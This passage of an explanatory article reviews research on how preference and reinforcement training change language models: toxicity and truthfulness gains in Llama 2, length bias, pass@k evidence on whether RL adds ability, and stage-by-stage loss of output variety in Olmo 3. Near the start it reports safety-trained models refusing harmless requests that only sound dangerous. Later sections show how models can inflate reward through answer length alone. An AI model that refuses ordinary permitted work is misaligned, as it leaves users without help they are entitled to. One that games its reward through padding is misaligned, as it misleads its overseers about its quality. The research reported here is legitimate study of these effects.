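The finished chat model did better than the 70-billion-parameter base model on two tests that don't depend on Meta's reward models. On a standard toxicity test, the share of toxic outputs fell from 24.6% to 0.01%. On the other test, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50% to 64%. Both comparisons start from the base model, so they combine the effects of SFT and RLHF.

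Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests as the amount of safety data grew. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. A safety score doesn't count these refusals as failures.

### The best sample, the typical sample and variety

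Touvron and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers to each training prompt and plotted the highest and median rewards. The highest reward kept rising as they sampled more answers, while the median stayed flat. The gap between the two is the potential gain from rejection sampling, which trains the model on the best answer.

That gap also roughly measures how much answers to the same prompt vary in quality. If the rewards followed a bell curve, the best of 100 answers would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the median on average. A smaller gap after RLHF would therefore suggest that quality varied less, at least among the better half of answers. Meta used the gap to estimate potential gains but did not report how it changed from SFT to RLHF. The plot also omits the lowest score among the samples, so it doesn't show how bad the worst answers were.

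A second plot shows the highest reward among up to 100 samples drawn at different temperatures from an SFT model and an RLHF model. The best temperature changed with training, and for the RLHF model it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. At the usual temperature of 1, the RLHF model's answers apparently varied too little for repeated sampling to work best.

The loss of variety depended on the prompt. Touvron and colleagues took 10 factual prompts, such as questions about capitals, and 10 creative ones, such as "Write a poem," and sampled 25 responses to each at 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences each response shares with the others. On factual prompts, later RLHF versions gave increasingly uniform answers, even at high temperatures. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still increased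 variety about as much as for the SFT model.

The formula for the optimum would suggest this result if a factual question has one high-scoring answer and a request for a poem has many. But ten prompts of each kind are a small sample, and Self-BLEU measures wording, which can be misleading. Olmo 3's stories, for example, became more varied in phrasing but more alike in content.

Meta did notice one loss in creative work. The third RLHF version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. The team had been training each version only on the best samples from the previous one. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, which suggests that repeated selection had removed a skill the reward still favored.

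Annotators' comparisons give indirect evidence of how much answers vary in quality. The share of pairs that annotators rated negligibly different or couldn't decide between rose sharply over 14 weekly batches. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models, which made it harder to choose between "two equally high-quality responses." The two responses in each pair came from different versions of the model at varying temperatures, so the trend doesn't quite measure one model's consistency. The prompts also became harder over time, which could itself have made answers harder to tell apart.

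### How much of the gain was length

People often prefer longer answers, and RLHF usually makes answers longer. A longer answer may contain more useful information, but it may also just look more thorough. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their RLHF and supervised models with 6.7 billion parameters. After adjusting for length, they found that labelers still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. Their reward model favored longer summaries more strongly than people did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

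In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human preferences between long answers to questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with conversations and machine-generated preferences. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

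To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Gains within bands made up 53% of the total rise in reward on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

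They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length $L$, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
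| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward for length alone reproduced nearly all the measured benefit. But the judges responded to more than length, since on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight SFT answers were longer than the length-trained model's answers and still did much worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the length-trained model won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

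Much of the added length was also unnecessary. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training kept answers to 128 tokens on average, and these shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with the 230-token answers from standard PPO.

This study shows that a win rate of around 60% can come from a reward that contains no information about whether an answer is right. Its judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may have their own bias toward length. The models it tested were small and the gains modest, so the result doesn't show that InstructGPT's larger advantage among human labelers came mostly from length. It is also unclear how much of Llama 2's advantage came from length, because the answers that Meta's annotators compared grew from an average of 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Some developers now correct for length during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026),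 an open post-training recipe, lowers the reward for overlong answers in its RLHF stage.

### Measuring the spread of quality

Win rates say little about the bad tail. Plotting every score gives more information, but a plot that pools answers to many prompts combines two kinds of variation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)$$

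The first term is the variance among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is the variance between prompts, some of which are harder than others. Suppose one model scores 8 on half of its answers to every prompt and 2 on the rest, while another scores 8 on every answer to half of the prompts and 2 on every answer to the others. With one answer per prompt, the two models have the same distribution of scores, but trying again can get a user a better answer only from the first model. Scoring a second answer to each prompt would distinguish them, since half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the first term.

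*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that if the reward matches true quality exactly, the RLHF optimum never raises the chance of an answer falling below any given quality level. This holds even when the variance rises, as in the three-class example at $\beta = 1$. Comparing low percentiles of the ratings before and after training would therefore be more informative than comparing variances. If the worst tenth of answers got worse, either the reward did not match true quality or training missed the optimum.

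Few reports from 2025 or 2026 make this comparison between SFT and preference-trained models. Most give averages. *Rufus-Air* tracks the reward during training, the score on separate test prompts and the mean length of answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) averages the scores that a stronger reward model gives its PPO models over 500 prompts. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) measures both tails by keeping the best and worst of several answers to each prompt, but it compares well-written and poorly written instructions. Better instructions improved both the best and the worst answers. The same method would work for comparing a model before and after RLHF.

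*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) shows box plots of reward scores for four versions of OPT-350M, a model with only 350 million parameters. The base model had the lowest median and the widest spread. SFT, alone or followed by DPO, raised the median and narrowed the spread. DPO without SFT improved on the base model but was less consistent than SFT. These results suggest that much of the gain in consistency comes from SFT. However, such a small model is weak evidence about modern assistants, and the plots don't separate variation among answers to the same prompt from variation between prompts.

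Generating several answers per prompt also protects against false conclusions about averages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the same four versions of a model twice, with one greedy answer per prompt. The safety difference between the original model and a version trained with GRPO changed sign between the two runs. Even with greedy decoding, only 11 to 32 of the responses to 200 reasoning problems were identical in both runs. Having the judge grade the saved answers five times didn't solve the problem, because this tested the consistency of the judge rather than the model. The main analysis therefore used eight new answers per prompt.

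*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared SFT and DPO on formal logic problems, sampling several answers to each and checking them with software. The SFT and DPO versions of its 4-billion-parameter model both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version another 8. For the 27-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points and the chance of succeeding on all four of four tries by 1.2 points. DPO made the models somewhat more dependable on problems they could already solve, but enabled them to solve very few new ones.

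## One try against many tries: was the good answer already there?

Ratings can show that people prefer a model's typical answer after RLHF, but not whether the model could already give that answer. Repeated sampling can test this. If the model usually fails a problem before RLHF but solves it once in fifty tries, it already had the ability and rarely used it. Researchers therefore measure pass@$k$, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ tries, before and after training, and compare the two curves as $k$ grows.

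If training only makes existing good answers more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large $k$ barely changes, because the original model also finds those answers given enough tries. If training adds ability, the trained model should score higher than the original at every $k$.

Most of these tests use RLVR on math, code or search, because counting successes requires a checker. Some of their findings should carry over to RLHF. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the two methods differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm. Both learn from answers the model samples, so both can miss a good answer that the model never samples. The size of the effects may not carry over, because many RLVR experiments, unlike typical RLHF, start from a base model and have no KL penalty. A reward model also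 gives graded scores, so RLHF can learn from a prompt even when every sampled answer is poor, while a right-or-wrong checker would give no signal.

### What a pass@k curve can show

Suppose a test has one easy problem, which the base model solves 30% of the time, and one hard problem, which it solves 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 95% on the easy problem and lowers it to zero on the hard one. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%. With seven tries per problem, though, the base model's average is slightly higher, at 52% against 50%. With 256 tries, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the easy one.

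The ideal reweighting described earlier would not produce this crossing. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal distribution multiplies the odds of success on every problem by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the success rate rises from 30% to 96% on the easy problem and from 2% to 53% on the hard one, so pass@k rises on both. When a real model's pass@k falls below the base model's at large $k$, training has lost correct answers that this optimum would have kept.

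A rising curve is ambiguous too. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. If training raises the success rate to 10%, 256 tries will almost certainly be enough. The ability to solve the problem then looks new at $k = 256$, although training only made an answer the base model could already give more likely. A pass@k test can show which answers a model is likely to find in a given number of samples, but not that an answer was impossible before training.

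### The case for reweighting

Most of the later studies respond to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared open models before and after RLVR, including Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B for math, and other models for programming and for problems with images. Each math problem was sampled between 128 and 1,024 times. The trained models were ahead on a single try, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On AIME, a hard American high-school math competition, two models trained by other teams started as much as 30 points ahead of their base models but ended up behind.

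The trained models also solved almost no problems that the originals couldn't. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, of which the original also solved 19.

Training left more problems with a success rate near 100%, more with a rate of zero, and fewer with rates of 10% or 20%. As a result, answers to the same problem varied less in quality, but some of that added consistency came from problems the model failed on every try.

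One training run shows how this developed. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
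| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, the first 150 steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In total, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Training made only part of the model's existing ability reliable, since even after all 450 steps the model solved only 28% of the new problems on one try, while the base model could solve 69% in 256 tries.

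The same experiments are weaker evidence that RLVR always narrows a model. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, using the 150-step checkpoint for one of them, GRPO. Three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, an easier set. These gains and losses were small. Short training hardly changed what the model could solve in 256 tries, and the clear losses came with longer training.

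Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although in theory the penalty should help to keep rare good answers. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that the penalty in RLHF protects them. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output had as much entropy as the base model's improved pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap, so reduced randomness alone doesn't explain the difference.

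### Lucky guesses and easy problems

At large $k$, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 tries. If base models guess more widely than trained ones, they could score higher by luck alone.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school math, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of them. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Each model then had six hard problems that could be judged clearly, and the base model had a valid solution to five of its six, while the trained model had one to four of its six. Programming is a stronger check, because a guess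 almost never passes a full set of tests, and the curves crossed there too. Luck doesn't explain the overall pattern, but the hand-checked AIME sample is too small to show how many of the hardest problems the base model really solves.

They also checked whether the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. The base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as its own more likely solutions. This check used only two AIME problems, and probability per token is a lenient measure for solutions hundreds of tokens long.

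A comparison with distillation shows that the test can detect new ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained to imitate long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and its whole pass@k curve was well above its base model's. Imitation can give a model solutions it would never have sampled, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward a solution after the model has sampled it.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the reweighting account on individual problems. They found 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly with greedy decoding but correctly after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem.

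| Tries | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The original model solved all 29 problems, and it got them right almost a quarter of the time on a single random try. The result explains well how training helps with problems that a model already solves some of the time, but it doesn't test problems that a model almost never solves.

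Du and colleagues also found that a higher pass@1 can partly reflect better formatting. In a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, short training raised accuracy from 5% to 17.5% under a strict grader that required the answer in a particular wrapper. The share of answers that used the wrapper rose from 9% to 53%. Accuracy changed much less under a lenient grader that ignored the wrapper. Strengthening a few internal features linked to formatting, without any training, raised accuracy to 19% under the strict grader. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy under the lenient grader from 30% to 41%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

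The reweighting view also appears in practical guides. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, has a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand."

### Results that point to new ability

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes models trained to answer questions by repeatedly searching a large collection of documents. The starting model was GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that could already use search tools. One version trained on biomedical questions whose answers are short reports, and a grader scored each report by how many of the expected facts it contained. After three rounds of training, the average score rose from 66 to 85. The better of two tries by the trained model beat the best of sixteen by the original, and the trained model scored higher at every number of tries up to sixteen.

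The measure averages graded scores over 65 questions, so a model can score higher by including one more fact in every report without solving any question that was previously impossible. The result therefore doesn't quite support the Databricks team's interpretation that the trained model solves in two attempts what the original can't solve in sixteen.

In their other experiment, they sorted the questions for a different search task by how often the original model succeeded in sixteen tries, and left the never-solved questions out of training. After training, the model answered 37% of those excluded questions correctly at least once, and no question went from always solved to never solved. The gain on the excluded questions is good evidence that the improvement spread beyond the questions used for training, which matters because the formula for the optimum treats every prompt separately. It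 is weaker evidence that the answers were absent before, because a question that the original model answers correctly 3% of the time has a 61% chance of going unsolved in sixteen tries, and in the math tests the curves often crossed only well beyond sixteen.

During a long search, the model has to summarize its own notes to fit them in its limited memory. *KARL* used one model to search and another to write the summaries, which gives a clearer picture of what the training changed.

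| Model that searches | Summaries by the original model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain comes from better summaries. Training improved a general skill that the original model already had in a weaker form, and that skill helped even when a different model did the searching. This is hard to describe as picking out one of the original model's existing answers, because each search takes dozens of steps and the skill affects many of them.

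*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limitation of GRPO. The model learns by comparing sampled answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing when all of them are wrong. It therefore can't learn from the hardest problems, where new ability would have to come from.

The method samples each problem 256 times to find those at the edge of the model's ability. A stronger model writes solutions to twenty of them, and the original model learns to imitate those solutions before training with ordinary GRPO. This cycle is repeated three times. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in 256 tries, the new models solved 226. They also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved,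 leaving 350 unsolved in total.

The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone expands the set of problems a model can solve. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which learned from a strong reasoning model, solved only 15% of MATH500 on one try, compared with 50% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer or to present it in a form the grader accepts. The results for ordinary RLVR varied widely. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37% for Qwen3-8B, but lowered pass@256 on MATH500 from 74% to 55% for a Llama model.

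Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether the training stage before reinforcement learning matters. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters, saved copies along the way, and applied RLVR to the copies either directly or after SFT. Direct RLVR raised the grade-school math score of a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at this stage failed to improve. Direct RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, it greatly raised pass@32, and RLVR then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

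Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already imitated correct solutions has less left to discover, so reinforcement learning mostly refines what SFT taught. This can't fully explain the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, because their math models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 tries, and in many of the earlier tests the base model needed more than that to catch up. Their result for models trained with SFT first is more relevant to RLHF, which usually follows SFT. SFT on about 23 different solutions per problem also gave better pass@8 and pass@32 than direct RLVR, so varied examples widened the model's range more than its own exploration did.

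### What differs between the tests

The number of tries explains some of the disagreement. Even in the experiments that favor reweighting, the trained model is often still ahead at 16 or 32 tries, so the search-agent and pretraining results don't contradict them. Cai and colleagues' results are an exception because they extend to 256 tries, but their experiment used a teacher.

The effect of RLVR depends on the starting model. A strong base model may already solve most of a benchmark in 256 tries, which leaves little room for improvement at that number of tries. A model early in pretraining has much more room to improve, and RLVR can raise its success rate at any number of tries.

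The length of the task also matters. A grade-school problem takes a few steps, and a base model can sometimes get them all right. A document search may take more than a hundred steps, so a model that does each one slightly better is far more likely to succeed overall.

Longer training lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run on a fixed set of 2,000 problems, but it added some reasoning ability in Du and colleagues' run. All of these experiments used open models, most with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and training runs much smaller than those of the leading developers, so they can't establish an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can add.

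### A few decisions that change the whole answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that account for a trained model's improvement over its base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then built a hybrid that runs both models on the same unfinished answer. It samples the next token from the base model unless the two models disagree on which token is most likely, in which case it uses the trained model's choice.

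The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Its answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, because every borrowed token changes the text that the base model continues from. The first borrowed token was always "Alright," and just making the base model begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain.

The benefit depended on making the right choice in context, and simple imitations of the trained model's habits did badly. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. Starting with "Alright" and then using the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7%.

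The team also sampled whole answers from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which makes likely answers even more likely. On MATH500 this recovered 18% of the gain for the same model. On AIME it did no better overall than greedy decoding. The improvement on hard problems therefore can't come only from concentrating on what the base model already favors. The reward has to identify answers that are better than their original probability suggests, as it does in the formula for the optimum.

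In a larger run with hundreds of samples per problem, the hybrid kept some of the variety that training had removed.

| | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

As usual, the trained model's lead over the base model disappeared by 256 tries. The hybrid was almost as reliable as the trained model on one try and solved significantly more problems than it in 256. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be chance. It runs two models for every token, so it isn't a practical replacement for either, but it shows that better decisions don't have to come with a loss of variety.

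Zhang and colleagues' result helps explain why both sides of the debate have a case, though they don't claim that the trained model found solutions the base model could never reach. Suppose a problem requires ten good decisions in a row, and a base model makes each one 20% of the time. It succeeds about once in ten million tries. If training raises each decision to 90%, the model succeeds about 35% of the time. At the level of tokens, training only reweighted choices that were already common, but the model can now produce a whole answer to a problem that nobody would ever have seen it solve before.

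### Token changes in chat models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provide the closest comparable evidence for RLHF in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same text so far and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

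The tokens that changed most were largely related to style and safety, such as "Hello," "However," "Remember" and the start of an apology. The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried facts. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first once it was given the chat model's opening words. The models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. After about the first five tokens, the chat model's choice was on average within the base model's top five.

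These figures understate the change for a user, because the base model is given the opening of the chat model's answer. On its own, it might have started with another question and never reached the facts. A single early token can also decide whether the model helps or refuses. The figures reflect the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, and Lin and colleagues found similarly few changed tokens in two models trained with SFT alone. Much of the shift in style may therefore come from imitation during SFT, with RLHF adding to it.

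If the opening of an answer has such a large effect, a good prompt should recover much of the benefit without further training. Lin and colleagues tested this with a fixed prompt containing general instructions and as few as three example answers in the style of a careful assistant. They rated the models' answers to 1,000 requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or surpassed their official chat versions, including Llama 2's, which was trained with RLHF.

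Prompting did worse in OpenAI's earlier comparison, where InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. Lin and colleagues used stronger base models and showed them complete example answers, which may explain the difference. Their result is strong evidence that these base models already had the knowledge and most of the writing ability that their chat versions showed. It is weaker evidence about difficult reasoning, where a good opening recovered only about a third of the gain on AIME.

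### What a rare good answer is worth

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries can solve it in principle. But someone would need about 700 samples to have an even chance of getting a correct answer, and they would also need a way to recognize it.

A rare success can still be useful if the answers can be checked. A programmer with reliable tests can generate a thousand programs and keep the one that passes. Someone asking for medical advice has no such test, and taking the most common answer would select one of the 999 failures. If training raises the success rate to 30%, two tries give about an even chance of at least one good answer, and a person may be able to compare two answers. RLHF mostly serves requests that have no reliable test, so making good answers common instead of rare can matter a lot to users, even if it adds nothing to what the model could produce in a thousand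 tries.

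## Training experiments that measure variety stage by stage

A pass@k test requires a way to mark answers right or wrong, so it doesn't work for summaries, stories or advice. For these, researchers measure variety directly. They save a copy of the model after each training stage, sample several answers to each prompt from each copy, and calculate how much the answers differ. Comparing the copies also shows which stage reduced variety, while comparing only the base model and the finished assistant shows just the total loss.

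### An early comparison of SFT, best-of-n and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of summarizing Reddit posts with Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: an SFT model, an RLHF model trained from it with PPO at $\beta = 0.05$, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. The reward model was trained on about 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. For general requests, they tested models that another team had trained in nearly the same way. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

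RLHF and best-of-16 both beat SFT on both tasks. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries and worse on general requests. The gains carried over to prompts unlike those in training. When the models summarized news articles instead of Reddit posts, all three did worse by similar amounts and stayed in the same order. The reward model picked the preferred summary almost as often for news (71.6%) as for Reddit posts (75.8%), so best-of-16 probably did worse on news because the SFT model's drafts were worse. The RLHF model held up best on requests with several steps that build on one another, the hardest of the unfamiliar prompts.

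To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled sixteen summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in their word sequences and in embedding distance. A third measure, which uses a separate model to check whether sentences from two summaries imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike than SFT summaries, so the RLHF model tended toward a common style regardless of the post's subject.

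Best-of-16 summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the SFT model's on the first two measures. Kirk and colleagues conclude that using a reward model can't by itself explain the common style, because best-of-16 uses the same reward model. But best-of-16 can move at most 1.84 nats from the model it samples, while Stiennon and colleagues' PPO run moved 14 nats. RLHF may have reduced variety more than best-of-16 did simply because it moved the model further.

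In Kirk and colleagues' tests, a stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied, even though it should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Yue and colleagues saw something similar in math, and neither result has a clear explanation.

The same trends appeared in five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. But the results on variety cover only summaries. In initial tests on general requests, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts and RLHF answers tend to be longer. They measured it only from the SFT stage onward, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

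### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages. Some found that variety in story writing dropped most during DPO, and others found that SFT reduced variety in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues suggested that the training data might explain the disagreement. They could check this using Olmo 3, because its developers released a checkpoint from every stage of several training sequences that start from the same base model.

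The Think sequence starts with SFT on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all produced by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow. The Instruct sequence starts from the Think model after SFT and adds a second round of SFT, on 2.2 million answers without reasoning from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO and RLVR stages. Six more models, called RL-Zero, are trained by applying RLVR directly to the base model, with rewards for math, code, following instructions or a general mixture. Including the base model, that makes 13 versions.

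Karouzos and colleagues gave all 13 the same 15 tasks, including summaries, code, math, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows the change in embedding-based diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept at the end |
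|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full sequences, SFT accounts for most of the loss of variety. DPO, the stage closest to RLHF, accounts for about a third of Instruct's total loss and very little of Think's. Someone who compared only the base model with the finished assistant could easily blame preference training for the variety lost during SFT.

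### SFT can restore variety as well as remove it

The 38% loss for Instruct is measured from the base model, but its SFT stage started from a Think model that had already lost 62%. The second round of SFT therefore restored, on average, about 40% of the variety the first had removed. Diversity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 0.353 to 0.119 in the first round and rose to 0.327 in the second. The second round increased diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks and reduced it on the other two.

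Some of the restored variety came from new mistakes. On algebra problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 56% in the second round of SFT. But the correct solutions also became more varied. Their average embedding distance rose from 0.051 to 0.110, close to the base model's 0.119, so SFT had not permanently erased other ways of writing correct solutions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, and recommend that developers who value variety avoid imitating only one or two teacher models. They also note that some of the recovery could come from retraining a narrowed model on any new data. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model on equal amounts of data, one with data from two sources and the other with data from many.

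The DPO results are similarly ambiguous. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO removed little variety from Think because SFT had left little to remove, while Instruct still had a wider range of answers to narrow. This is plausible, but the two DPO stages used different preference pairs, which could also explain the difference. DPO doesn't always reduce variety. On grade-school math, it raised Instruct's diversity from 0.105 to 0.141, and RLVR then cut it to 0.078. Accuracy rose at both stages, from 73% to 77% and then to 80%.

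Think and Instruct ended with similar amounts of variety. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that training data affects when variety disappears more than how much remains. But there are only two training sequences, and they share their first round of SFT, so they are weak evidence for a general lower limit on variety.

### Why reinforcement learning alone kept so much

The 93% figure for RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning needn't narrow a model much. But these models also improved much less, and a model that has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models' single-try accuracy on grade-school math was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, while it preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories more than 97% of the time.

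Diversity also varied widely between tasks. The RL-Zero version rewarded for following instructions kept about 99% of the base model's diversity on average, but only 55% on everyday requests. On a test of predicting a program's output, its answers were twice as varied as the base model's.

On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, the same RL-Zero version did become more reliable without its correct answers becoming less varied. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 60%, and the average distance between its correct answers rose from 0.333 to 0.371. Instruct reached 82% accuracy, but its correct answers were less than half as varied, with an average distance of 0.155. The RL-Zero result covers only one version on one task, and that version was trained directly for the skill being tested.

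Reward and variety can rise together when the most common answer is a bad one. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and each of four correct answers 10% of the time. The entropy of this distribution is 1.23 nats. If training removes the wrong answer and gives each correct answer a 25% chance, the entropy rises to 1.39 nats. Entropy would then fall only if further training favored one correct answer over the others.

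### Separating lost errors from lost alternatives

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all sixteen answers and among only the correct ones. If training had removed only errors, diversity among the correct answers would have stayed the same.

On grade-school math, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By this comparison, about 70% of the lost variety came from correct answers becoming more alike. Karouzos and colleagues report this share for each task, as shown below.

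| Task | Share of the loss due to narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Math (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

These shares depend on the method. On some tasks, the simple ratio of the two drops is higher than the paper's figure. For Think on MBPP, it is about 65% instead of 38%. The average structural difference between correct programs on that task also fell from 0.93 to 0.59, which suggests considerable narrowing. On HumanEval, nearly all of the loss came from a drop in errors under both methods.

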